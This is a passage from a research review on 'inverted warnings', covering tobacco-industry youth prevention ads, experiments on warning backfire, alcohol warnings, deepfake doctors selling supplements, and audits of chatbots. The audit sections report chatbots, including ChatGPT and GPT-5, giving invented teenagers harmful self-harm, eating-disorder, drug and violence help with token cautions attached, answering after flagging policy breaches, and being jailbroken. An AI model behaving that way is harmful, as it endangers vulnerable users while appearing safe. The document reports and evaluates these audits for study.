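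The companies gave a different account in public. Their witnesses in US lawsuits between 1992 and 2002 called youth smoking a great concern and said the programmes were meant to delay decisions about smoking until age 18. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might want fewer children to smoke and also want credit for saying so. But the memo is better evidence of motive than Smith and colleagues could get from magazine advertisements, because it was not written for the public.

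It is less clear that the advertisements were inverted warnings, because a teenager who follows the advice "Think. Don't smoke." does not smoke. If the campaign served the company by winning over legislators and parents, it worked through people it did not address, and a classifier could not detect that from the wording. There is some evidence that such advertising helped the industry's image. Donovan and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which young people exposed to tobacco industry advertising of this kind had more favourable attitudes to tobacco companies than those who reported no exposure.

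Young people sometimes rate the tobacco industry's advertisements as highly as those of health organisations. Donovan and colleagues showed 257 Australians aged 14 to 18 one of three industry advertisements each, and compared their answers with those from earlier tests of health campaigns. Among smokers aged 14 and 15, 11% said that the industry advertisement made them feel "a lot" that they did not want to smoke in future, compared with 3% to 13% for different health advertisements. But among non-smokers aged 16 to 18, the figure was 18% for the industry advertisements and 42% for health advertisements that associated smoking with disgusting things such as maggots.

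*What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed eight anti-smoking advertisements to 125 pupils in Beijing and Kunming. The pupils found the Philip Morris advertisement the least credible, but 82% said it made them less likely to try smoking, compared with 76% for a celebrity's appeal. The Philip Morris advertisement also used humour, so the pupils may have been reacting to its style rather than to anything specific to tobacco industry advertisements.

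In *Effect of televised, tobacco company–funded smoking prevention advertising*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) looked at smoking itself. They used television ratings from 75 US media markets to estimate how often young people in each market saw the tobacco companies' advertisements, then combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 pupils from 1999 to 2002. They adjusted for pupils' characteristics, tobacco policies and other anti-smoking advertising on television.

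The advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to what pupils believed, intended or did. Those aimed at parents were associated with unfavourable outcomes among pupils in grades 10 and 12, mostly aged 15 to 18. The table shows the change associated with each additional viewing in the four months before the survey.

| Outcome, grades 10 and 12 | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
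|---|---|---|
| Seeing smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Approving of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Intending to smoke in future | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Having smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.19 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 20 out of 100 pupils smoke, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.12 raises the odds to 0.28, or about 22 smokers out of 100. In this example, one more viewing is therefore associated with about two more smokers per 100 pupils, not 12 more. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and none of the intervals in the table includes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

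The association is small for one viewing but would add up quickly. If each additional viewing multiplied the odds by 1.12, five more would raise the share of smokers in the example from 20% to about 31%. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few advertisements aimed at other people, which is a reason to suspect that the estimate also reflects other differences between places or periods.

Such differences are possible because nobody assigned the advertisements at random. Pupils in markets with high exposure may have watched more television. The weak results for the youth advertisements count somewhat against this explanation, since heavy viewers should have seen more of both kinds, unless the two ran in different programmes. Alternatively, a company may have bought more airtime where youth smoking was already a public concern. The exposure figures are also market averages, so they do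 not show whether the pupils who smoked had seen the advertisements. Randomised experiments avoid these problems by controlling who sees which message. Researchers have run them on both industry prevention advertisements and responsibility messages.

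## Experiments on whether the form of a warning persuades people

Writers of inverted warnings want different reactions from readers. A scammer who invents a danger needs people to believe the warning and act on it, while an advertiser who adds a caution needs people to think well of the company without being put off the product. Most experiments address the advertiser's case by testing whether a warning can make a risky product, or the company that sells it, more attractive.

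### How a warning could help a seller

A warning that admits a drawback makes an advertisement two-sided, which may make the seller look honest. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, argue that two-sided messages leave people feeling better informed and more confident about the product. If so, people should trust an advertisement with a warning more than the same advertisement without one. The warning will help the product only if this added trust outweighs the fear it creates.

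Steinhart and colleagues predicted that an advertisement with a warning would, over time, become more persuasive than one without, because the danger fades from people's minds while the trust remains. They expected the same when people think about buying something in the distant future. This prediction goes further than the known sleeper effect, in which a message's negative impact weakens over time. On its own, that effect would only make the two advertisements about equally persuasive.

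A warning may also make people want what it warns against more, because they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. Psychologists call this reactance. Reactance should appear immediately, mostly among people who already drink or smoke, or who dislike being told what to do.

The remaining explanation concerns warnings that repeat a false claim to deny it. Familiar claims tend to seem true, so people who remember the claim but forget the denial may come to believe it. If this explanation is right, the harm should appear after a delay, increase when the warning is repeated, and be greatest among people with a poor memory for details.

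### Orders for cigarettes and sweetener

Steinhart and colleagues ran four studies in Israel. In the first, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a warning about the risks of smoking, and could then order packs at $2 each. Half expected delivery within a day and half in three months. When delivery was a day away, the warning cut the average order from 3.00 packs to 0.75. When it was three months away, people who had seen the warning ordered an average of 5.16 packs, compared with 0.87 for people who hadn't.

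The second and fourth studies found the same reversal. The second offered artificial sweetener to 74 women who already used such products, either right after they saw the advertisement or two weeks later. In the fourth, 76 men rated a hair-loss medicine whose advertisement either warned of weight gain or gave no such warning.

| Study and measure | Timing | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
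| 1: packs of cigarettes ordered | Delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| 2: packages of sweetener ordered | Right after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| | Two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| 4: attractiveness of hair-loss medicine (1 to 7) | Right after the advertisement | 3.17 | 4.29 |
| | Two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

Part of each reversal comes from the people who saw no warning, who ordered much less and gave much lower ratings in the delayed conditions. Women who saw no warning and could buy at once ordered the most sweetener, so a seller who can sell immediately would do better to leave the warning out.

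The fourth study also measured trust. Right after seeing the advertisement, men trusted it about equally with the warning (3.56 out of 7) and without it (3.65). Two weeks later, the scores were 4.88 with the warning and 3.35 without it. The warning did not increase trust immediately, contrary to the simplest version of the two-sided explanation.

The third study, with 34 men, is weaker evidence. All of them saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug with a warning about side effects such as heart disease. Men who thought the drug would go on sale the following year found it more attractive than men who expected it soon (4.67 against 3.74), and trusted the advertisement more. But nobody saw the advertisement without the warning, so the later product may have seemed more appealing with or without one.

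The samples were small for the conclusions that Steinhart and colleagues drew. The two groups waiting three months for their cigarettes had only 34 people in total. The group that saw the warning ordered an average of 5.16 packs, with a standard deviation of 7.38. Since nobody can order fewer than zero packs, a spread that wide means a few people ordered a lot. One person who ordered 30 packs would have raised the average of a group this size by more than 1.5. The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 8.2 packs for the difference between the groups, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

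A study with about 17 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with the same reliability would take about 100 people per group. Small studies can find real effects, but their significant results tend to overstate the size of those effects, because smaller differences would not have reached significance. Three of the six comparisons in the table had p values of 0.05 or 0.06, close to the usual threshold for significance.

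No other team appears to have published a direct replication. Steinhart and colleagues asked 23 marketing professors how evaluations of the cigarette advertisement would change over time. On average, the professors rated a change for the worse as more likely than a change for the better. The researchers present this as a sign that their finding is counterintuitive, but it also means expert opinion does not independently support the finding.

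### Doubts about the underlying theory

Steinhart and colleagues based their prediction on construal level theory, the theory that people think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones. In their account, trustworthiness is an abstract feature of an advertisement and a side effect is a concrete detail, so distance should make people give more weight to trustworthiness than to the side effect. The four small studies would be more believable if the theory were well established.

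Large replications have weakened the case for construal level theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. One of its four experiments repeated a 1998 study, co-written by Trope, that found people think of actions in the distant future more in terms of their purpose and less in terms of concrete steps. The original effect was 0.92 standard deviations, and the new estimate, from 2,941 participants, was 0.08. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 other published studies, chosen at random, also failed to replicate.

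Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the project led by Calderon included many inattentive participants and non-native speakers, and that some translations and instructions were poor. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalysed part of the data and when they ran a new study. These flaws could explain some of the shrinkage, but not the failures in the separate audit unless it had similar problems.

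None of these replications tested warnings, so the results of Steinhart and colleagues could be right for another reason. Forgetting could plausibly explain the results for the sweetener and the hair-loss medicine, because people may remember that a company warned them but forget what it warned them about. In a follow-up with 100 women, general memories such as "I saw a warning" made up 21% of recollections within minutes of the sweetener advertisement and 63% days later. Forgetting cannot explain the cigarette orders, though, because everyone placed them right after seeing the advertisement, so that result depends most on the disputed theory.

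### Resistance to prevention advertisements

Tobacco companies' campaigns against youth smoking are a good test of reactance because they tell teenagers not to do something. In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 832 pupils aged 14 to 17 at a large Californian high school to watch five advertisements. Some saw smoking prevention advertisements from Philip Morris or Lorillard, others saw ones from the American Legacy Foundation, a non-profit, and the rest saw advertisements about drunk driving.

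Intentions to smoke did not differ between the groups, so the industry advertisements had no boomerang effect on that measure. Neither they nor the foundation's advertisements reduced intentions to smoke. The pupils rated the industry advertisements less favourably than the foundation's, but had more favourable attitudes to tobacco companies after seeing the industry's.

The experiment is much larger than any of Steinhart and colleagues' studies, and it randomised exposure to a real campaign. But it measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so it does not show whether the goodwill lasted. A single session is also less exposure than the months covered by the school surveys that linked parent-targeted advertisements with more smoking.

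*Neurophysiological Measures of the Perception of Antismoking Public Service Announcements* cites Henriksen and colleagues' finding that adolescents who were more prone to reactance rated youth prevention advertisements more negatively. But people who dislike a message don't necessarily do the opposite of what it recommends. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter* followed adult smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States and found that those who reacted more strongly against health warnings were no less likely to try to quit later, and in some analyses were more likely to. The smokers were not randomly assigned to feel annoyed, so annoyance may partly be a sign that a smoker had paid attention to the warning.

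Ordinary prevention advertising can also work as intended. Kowitt (2023) randomly assigned 623 US adolescents to watch one of four videos. One of these, a vaping prevention advertisement from the Food and Drug Administration, made viewers' attitudes to vaping more negative.

### Alcohol warnings and responsible-drinking posters

Experiments on alcohol have had less consistent results. Brown, Stautz and colleagues (2015), in *The Cognitive and Behavioural Impact of Alcohol Promoting and Alcohol Warning Advertisements*, showed 373 British adults advertisements for alcohol, government warnings about alcohol, or advertisements for banking, then offered them a voucher for either a pub or a coffee shop. About 30% of the alcohol and banking groups chose the pub, compared with 31% of the warning group. Across the whole sample, the type of advertisement had no significant effect on attitudes either.

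Heavier drinkers reacted differently on one measure, which timed how fast people sorted words to detect associations they might not report. Their negative associations with alcohol weakened after the warnings. Brown and colleagues suggest reactance as the cause. But the ordinary alcohol advertisements, which forbid nothing, weakened heavier drinkers' negative associations by almost the same amount (standardised effects of -0.17 for the advertisements and -0.19 for the warnings). Seeing drinks on the screen may therefore matter more than hearing a prohibition, in which case showing drinks in a warning can undermine its message.

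A year later, two of the same researchers got a more encouraging result in *Viewing alcohol warning advertising reduces urges to drink in young adults* (Stautz and Marteau, 2016). They randomly assigned 152 drinkers aged 18 to 25 to watch different sets of six advertisements. Those who saw warnings reported weaker urges to drink than those who saw advertisements for products other than alcohol, by 3.8 points on a scale from 8 to 56. The study found no boomerang effect among heavier drinkers, but it could have detected only a large one. It did not measure how much participants drank.

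The warnings seem to have worked because they were unpleasant. Many showed injuries, vomiting or harm to other people, and viewers' displeasure statistically accounted for the whole effect. Advertisers usually design their cautions to be pleasant. If warnings work by displeasing people, a line such as "Relax Responsibly" is unlikely to discourage anyone, whatever it advises.

Posters that recommend moderation have had mixed effects. Moss, Evans and Albery (2017), in *Effect of Health Messages on Alcohol Attitudes and Intentions*, studied 94 underage drinkers at five London colleges. Some saw posters from a British responsible-drinking campaign, and others saw posters about general health. The students either discussed the posters or heard an unrelated talk while the posters hung on the classroom wall.

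Students' attitudes to drinking became slightly more negative with the responsible-drinking posters and slightly more positive with the health posters. Students who had the responsible-drinking posters on the wall also came to view drunkenness more negatively, yet they expected to get drunk more often once they turned 18. The researchers assigned whole colleges rather than individual students to each condition, so most conditions used students from a single college. Differences between colleges could have produced this pattern, and so could chance, because the study measured six outcomes in a small sample.

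Another experiment shows how hard it is to isolate a caution's effect. *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements* compared an alcohol advertisement, another focused on responsible drinking, and public health campaigns. The videos also differed in how many drinks they showed and for how long. Without an alcohol-free video for comparison, the researchers could not tell whether all the videos had increased intentions to drink or none had. They recommend comparing videos that differ only in the persuasive message, the same principle as using matched pairs to test classifiers.

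People can also misuse some of the true information on alcohol labels. The review *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* found some evidence that young adults rated the benefits of alcohol more highly after seeing warnings. It also describes a study in which young people used information about standard drinks to drink more, although another study linked the same kind of information with drinking less. Telling people how much alcohol a drink contains helps those who want to drink more as well as those who want to cut down.

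### A health warning beside a misleading claim

Most of these experiments test a warning on its own or against an ordinary advertisement. In *The Impact of Health Warnings in e-Cigarette Content on Instagram*, Vranken, Binder and Matthes (2025) tested whether a warning changes the effect of a misleading claim beside it. They showed mock Instagram posts to about 600 German adults, 551 of whom were in the main analysis. In the posts, influencers promoted an invented e-cigarette brand, Easypuff.

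The researchers varied the captions and the warnings separately. Some captions called e-cigarettes safer than cigarettes and left out their harms, while others described neutral features such as the battery. Some pictures had a warning box stating that the product contained nicotine and that nicotine is addictive. With the four resulting versions of the posts, the researchers could measure the warning's effect both with and without the misleading claim.

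People who read the misleading claim expected less harm to their health from vaping than people who did not (5.25 against 5.58 on a seven-point scale), a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The warning had no significant effect on attitudes, expected harm or intentions to vape, even though 74% of those who saw it could identify its exact wording afterwards.

The experiment also found no sign that the warning made the claim more or less persuasive. A caution could lend credibility to the claims around it, as the two-sided explanation suggests, or it might encourage readers to think more critically, but neither effect was detectable. Steinhart and colleagues would predict an advantage only after a delay, which this experiment did not include. In the short term, the misleading claim influenced people with or without the warning, so a classifier would be mistaken to treat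 the post as safer because of it.

Vranken and colleagues offer six possible reasons why the warning failed. The pictures of attractive people vaping may have drawn attention away from the warning, and people may trust influencers more than governments. The warning may also have confused readers by contradicting the captions. Another reason, especially relevant to inverted warnings, is that many people vape for the nicotine, so a notice that the product contains it may even be attractive. The e-cigarette maker blu used a similar idea more openly in its box announcing that its product contained flavour.

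Such warnings had some effect in two of the three earlier social media experiments that Vranken and colleagues describe. In one, warnings on a celebrity's Instagram posts made the brand less appealing and reduced intentions to vape. In another, warnings on X made e-cigarettes seem less healthy, but not when the picture showed someone demonstrating their use. The third, on Instagram, found no effect on expectations or intentions. The context of a warning apparently affects whether it works.

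### Warnings that repeat false claims

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon, Park and Schwarz studied whether warning people that a claim is false can make it seem true later because it is familiar. They told younger and older adults whether various consumer claims were true or false, and later tested what they remembered. According to Xing's *Notes on Skurnik et al. (2005)*, hearing three times that a claim was false helped both age groups remember it as false after 30 minutes. After three days, the repetition still helped younger adults, but older adults remembered 40% of these claims as true, compared with 28% of claims they had heard denied only once.

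In a second experiment, some participants heard a claim several times and learned only at the end that it was false. For these participants, repetition made memory worse even after a short delay, and older adults remembered 35% of the repeated false claims as true. The warning came too late for participants to link it firmly to the claim.

These figures compare three warnings with one. People often take them as evidence that warnings backfire, but without a no-warning comparison they do not show that older adults would have been better off hearing nothing. Even in the worst condition, participants remembered fewer than half of the false claims as true.

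Later research has made a general backfire effect look unlikely. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (2017), Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky found that adults over 65 were worse at retaining corrections over time, but a correction that wears off is a smaller problem than one that leaves people more misinformed. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the debate in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) and suggested that backfire effects are not robust, noting that recent studies had failed to find them even under conditions that should favour them.

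### From honest warnings to inverted ones

Nearly all of these experiments used warnings that named a real danger and advised people to avoid it. Inverted warnings differ from these in ways that could make them more or less persuasive.

Advertisers' cautions often name no danger. "Please Flaunt Responsibly" gives drinkers nothing to fear, so it may avoid the immediate fall in sales that Steinhart and colleagues found. But two-sided advertisements earn trust by admitting a drawback, and this one admits none. It might still make the company look responsible. The best evidence for this comes from Henriksen and colleagues, who found that pupils thought better of tobacco companies after seeing the companies' prevention advertisements. There is no comparable evidence that such messages increase sales.

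The seller's apparent motive may also matter, since a company that warns customers voluntarily could seem more honest than one that is obeying a law. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies but failed, because most participants did not believe that the warning was voluntary. Their results therefore concern warnings that people thought were required, whereas most inverted warnings are voluntary.

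The debate about backfire matters much less for false-alarm scams, because the scammer wants the warning to work. Stautz and Marteau's study, in which young drinkers reported weaker urges to drink after a few minutes of unpleasant videos, is more relevant here than Steinhart and colleagues' study of smokers. But reporting a weaker urge to drink is very different from moving one's savings to a stranger's account, and none of these experiments presented people with a false danger and a harmful remedy.

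There is the least evidence on how people respond to harmful advice with a caution attached. If people remember the gist of a text longer than its details, they might later recall that it seemed responsible but forget what it warned against. A reader who wants the advice might instead remember the details and ignore the caution. An experiment could test this by giving people the same bad but harmless advice, such as a poor way to store bread, with a caution for some and without one for others, and checking a few weeks later who had followed it.

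## Case reports and audits of AI-generated warnings

Fact-checkers and journalists have collected AI-generated videos that use a health worry to sell a product, and several teams have tested how chatbots combine warnings with harmful advice. These reports and tests provide more evidence about what AI systems produce than about how people respond to it.

### AI in false-alarm scams

Criminals could already copy the name and layout of the FBI's complaint site. With AI, they could also make a fake video of a senior FBI leader recommending the copy, like the one the FBI described in July 2026.

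It is less clear how much AI makes a written alert more convincing. Better writing would not improve a word-for-word copy of a bank's text message. AI could plausibly help more when the scammer has to improvise, such as when answering a customer's doubts or writing in an unfamiliar language. Total losses to impersonation scams cannot confirm this, because they include losses from messages made with and without AI.

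A better test would send one group of people a false alarm written by a person, send a comparable group an AI-written version of the same alarm, and count how many in each group follow the instructions. It should report results for security alerts separately from those for other bait, such as prizes or job offers, because AI may help more with some kinds than with others.

### Synthetic doctors who sell supplements

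In August 2025 a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, that he was on TikTok, where he had no account. According to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, someone had altered real footage of him at a conference. In the altered video he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause in which women who get too hot at night put one leg outside the blanket. At the end he appeared to recommend a probiotic from the US company Wellness Nest, with a link in the account's profile.

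The video is only partly like a warning. It names a problem and offers a remedy, but having a leg outside the blanket is hardly dangerous. Still, like a false virus alert, it tells people about a problem they may not have known they had, then directs them to a product. The supposed symptom is also so common that many viewers will recognise it, and one commented, "OMG that's so me."

The same account had posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, in which he also seemed to talk about menopause. Full Fact found similar videos on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube, and four US academics confirmed that TikTok videos of them were fake. Full Fact gives no total for the videos and did not count how many opened with a symptom or a danger. It found some of the accounts by searching for links to Wellness Nest's website, so the search method may partly explain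 the company's prominence.

Some advertisements use doctors who may not exist. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes a video that prominently displayed the logo of the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital group, above a sign that misspelled the clinic's name. A check for the invisible watermark that Google adds to its AI-generated content found none, but the video could still be AI-generated, since other companies' tools may not add that watermark.

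The Taylor-Robinson video had more than 365,000 views, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks by the time TikTok banned the account. These figures don't measure how many people believed the video or bought the probiotic. One commenter thought the products sounded worth trying but expensive. Taylor-Robinson said a friend's wife almost believed it before her daughter told her it was fake.

TikTok found no violation when the university reported the videos. After Taylor-Robinson and his children complained, it limited the videos' visibility but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact contacted the company in September, and blamed the delay on a moderating error. TikTok said the videos broke its rules on impersonation and misinformation. If the same sales pitch came from an invented doctor, the impersonation rule might not apply, and a moderator or classifier would then have to judge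 the health claims.

### A caution followed by harmful advice

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has repeatedly tested whether chatbots give harmful advice. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, whose problems involved self-harm, eating disorders, or alcohol and drugs. They prepared 20 questions for each teenager and held conversations of up to two hours.

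They also sent each of the 60 questions 20 times to a version of GPT-4o, the model they had used in the conversations, through OpenAI's developer interface. Researchers labelled 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) as harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The share of harmful answers was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for alcohol and drugs, and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

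All the harmful answers came from 36 of the 60 questions, and about 89% of the answers to those 36 were harmful. Whether an answer was harmful therefore depended mostly on the question. Repeating each question 20 times added little information about other questions, so the sample is effectively smaller than 1,200 answers. The list included requests that no chatbot should fulfil and some ordinary ones, such as which foods relieve stress. The 53% figure describes this list and is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT gave teenagers harmful advice in everyday use.

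In the longer conversations, 45 of the 60 questions led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 in the repeated test. The researchers suggest that hidden instructions may have made the public version of ChatGPT more compliant. They could also press on after a refusal in conversation, which they did not do in the repeated test, and this may be another reason for the difference.

Two Associated Press journalists read more than three hours of the conversations. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. ChatGPT also often provided useful information, such as a crisis hotline number. In one conversation, it planned a party for the invented boy around alcohol and illegal drugs, specifying what to take and when. Center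 for Countering Digital Hate researchers recorded that the plan ended with a warning about a "serious overload", which was accurate, and an offer to make a playlist.

ChatGPT also sometimes flagged a question as a possible breach of its content policy and then answered it anyway. If the system doesn't act on a flag, even a correct one is of little use to the person asking.

OpenAI did not directly address the findings. It told the Associated Press that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, and that conversations can begin harmlessly and then change.

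### How often harmful answers carried a caution

For the August 2025 report, researchers recorded whether each harmful answer contained a warning, but neither the report's key findings nor the group's shorter account, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), gives the number that did. Both report that 47% of the harmful answers suggested a way to continue the conversation.

An older test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) did report how often warnings appeared. The Center put 20 requests about eating disorders to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI, then repeated them with "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety features. Of the 120 answers, 54 were harmful, and 94% of those (which works out to 51) included a warning that the content might be dangerous and advice to seek medical help. In the same study, only three of 19 harmful results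 from image generators carried a warning.

The 94% figure shows that cautions were a poor sign of safety in those chatbots, though the models date from June 2023 and 40 of the 54 harmful answers came from jailbreaks. It does not show that cautions were a sign of harm, because the researchers published no matching figure for harmless answers. My AI refused all 20 of the ordinary requests and encouraged users to see a medical professional. Advice to seek help appeared both in refusals and in answers that gave harmful instructions, so a classifier could not have told the two apart by looking for that advice.

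The 2025 report also claims that ChatGPT had not become safer on eating disorders since 2023, when 41% of prompts brought harmful responses. But that figure combines six products, including image generators, and half of the chatbot tests used jailbreaks. ChatGPT alone gave harmful answers to four of the 20 ordinary requests in 2023. The questions also differed between the two years, so the figures cannot show a trend.

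### Tests of GPT-5

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from outright refusals to safe answers. This could reduce unnecessary refusals, but a model that answers more often also has more chances to include material it should have left out, with a warning attached.

In September 2025, researchers tested GPT-5 using an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI through its European reporting form. In two weeks they received one reply, with no indication of which report it answered.

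All four published examples include cautious wording. In the two about eating disorders, ChatGPT warns that a very low-calorie diet is unsafe without medical supervision and that extreme weight-loss methods are harmful. In the two about suicide, it mainly describes its own answer as careful, safe or educational. Such a description is even weaker evidence of safety than a warning, because it doesn't mention the danger to the reader. The examples show how GPT-5 introduced such answers, but not how often it did so, because the researchers chose which ones to publish. Outsiders also can't check how harmful the answers were, since the researchers removed the harmful parts before publication.

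In October 2025 the same group published a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 120 prompts about similar topics. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). GPT-5 often put its warnings right next to the risky content, which the researchers called a "token gesture", but Quinn doesn't say how many answers did this.

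The difference between the models could be due to chance. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. GPT-4o's results also varied between the group's tests, from 53% in August to 43% in October, so the choice of questions or the model version may have mattered as much as the change to GPT-5.

The figures for follow-up suggestions raise a similar problem. Quinn reports that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%, but the August test had found such suggestions in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful answers. The October gap between the two models is too large to be chance, but the group may have used a different version of GPT-4o, or a different definition of encouragement, than in August.

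According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the October study did not reflect improvements it had made early that month, including an updated GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. This is OpenAI's own measure, and a response can fall short in many ways besides giving harmful advice with a caution.

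The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that problems remained after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Testers compared answers to more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed or got worse. The assessment rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. This rating also covers features such as alerts to parents, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers.

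### Audits that grade the caution and the advice separately

An audit can hide answers that combine caution and harm if it has no separate category for them. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by sorting answers into three groups. A total refusal gave no usable advice, and an answer with no refusal did what the user asked. A "partial refusal" contained a warning or some sign of reluctance but still gave usable advice about food or dieting.

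The researchers built 11,712 prompts, each combining what the user says about themselves with a request. Either part could be neutral or risky. For example, a user might mention an eating disorder and ask an ordinary question about food, or mention no disorder and ask for an extreme diet. None of the three models consistently refused when any advice would be unsafe.

A clinician co-author reviewed 268 answers and marked as unsafe up to about 30% of answers to neutral prompts and 68.2% of those in risky contexts. The three models were small open models from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots. Refusals were also classified using keyword lists, so an answer with an unusually worded caution could be counted as no refusal rather than a partial refusal.

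Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, tested the newer open models Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6. They took 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum and asked each one alone and with each of 16 short user profiles, for 1,649 prompts per model. Anthropic's Claude graded the answers for seven kinds of harm. It was instructed to consider the likely effect on a vulnerable user rather than the tone, and not to excuse harmful advice because it came with a disclaimer.

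High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. When the profile openly mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. The models apparently missed hints in the questions that a clinician might have noticed. These results also complicate judging a text by its function, because the same diet advice may be reasonable for one reader and harmful for another. A general caution such as "consult a doctor" does not solve this for readers who don't think they are ill.

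The safety score could make some harmful answers look safer than they are. An answer earns two points for each of the seven harms if the risk is low, one if it is medium and none if it is high, and the score is the total divided by 14. An answer with a high risk of encouraging disordered eating but a low risk of the other six harms would score 12 out of 14, or 86%. The researchers left refusals out of the score and reported them separately, so a model could not raise its score by refusing everything.

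According to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025 and analysed 720 responses to 18 scenarios. The test used violent requests and reported help and discouragement as separate rates. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped would-be attackers more than half the time. Claude discouraged users in 76% of its responses. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses, so any discouragement it offered must have accompanied help. For the other chatbots, the two rates alone do not show how often the same answer did both.

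| Audit | Size | Treatment of a caution joined to harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2023 | 120 chatbot answers | Harmful; 94% of harmful answers had a caution |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, August 2025 | 1,200 answers | Harmful; warnings recorded separately |
| Cueto, on the test of violent requests | 720 answers | Separate rates for help and discouragement |
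| Pucci and colleagues | 11,712 prompts | "Partial refusal" |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,649 question versions per model | Graded by likely effect; no credit for a disclaimer |

All of these audits examined what chatbots wrote, and none followed real users to see what they did next. In most of them, the users were invented. The forum questions came from real people, but the models' answers went to a grader rather than back to the forum.

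### What AI changes

The clearest change is in the imitation of trusted people. Selbie called the fake videos of himself "an amazing imitation", although he thought their content was nonsense. But AI can still make obvious mistakes, such as the misspelled words on the fake hospital sign. Views and comments are a poor measure of how many people a fake deceives.

There is also good evidence that chatbots can add personal detail. O'Brien and Ortutay describe conversations in which ChatGPT wrote separate farewell letters for the invented girl's parents, siblings and friends. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that this makes chatbots more dangerous than search engines, which return existing pages instead of a plan written for one person. The concern is reasonable, but his group did not test search engines, so it did not measure the difference. The supplement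 videos are not personalized, since every viewer of a video hears the same pitch.

Claims about volume are weaker. Full Fact describes a growing wave of AI-driven misinformation, with examples from several platforms and languages. But it did not count such videos over time, and its search started with one company's links, so it cannot show how common they are overall. More reports could also mean that doctors and journalists have become better at spotting fakes.

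AI probably lowers the cost of these advertisements, because a seller no longer needs a doctor's cooperation or a film crew. Full Fact found a blog that claimed to explain how to make money from deepfakes promoting Wellness Nest, with guides to writing scripts in different languages and imitating real voices. The company pays people who bring in customers through their links, so someone could profit from a fake video without the company asking for it. Wellness Nest said that the accounts were not affiliated with it and that its rules forbid misleading claims.

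Full Fact reports no production costs or earnings, and a blog that promises easy money does not prove that anyone earned it. Some of the links contained what looked like referral codes, which companies use to track who sent them a customer. Wellness Nest may therefore have records of any sales the fake doctors generated, but it did not tell Full Fact whether there were any.

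## Controlled tests of whether classifiers and refusals follow wording or content

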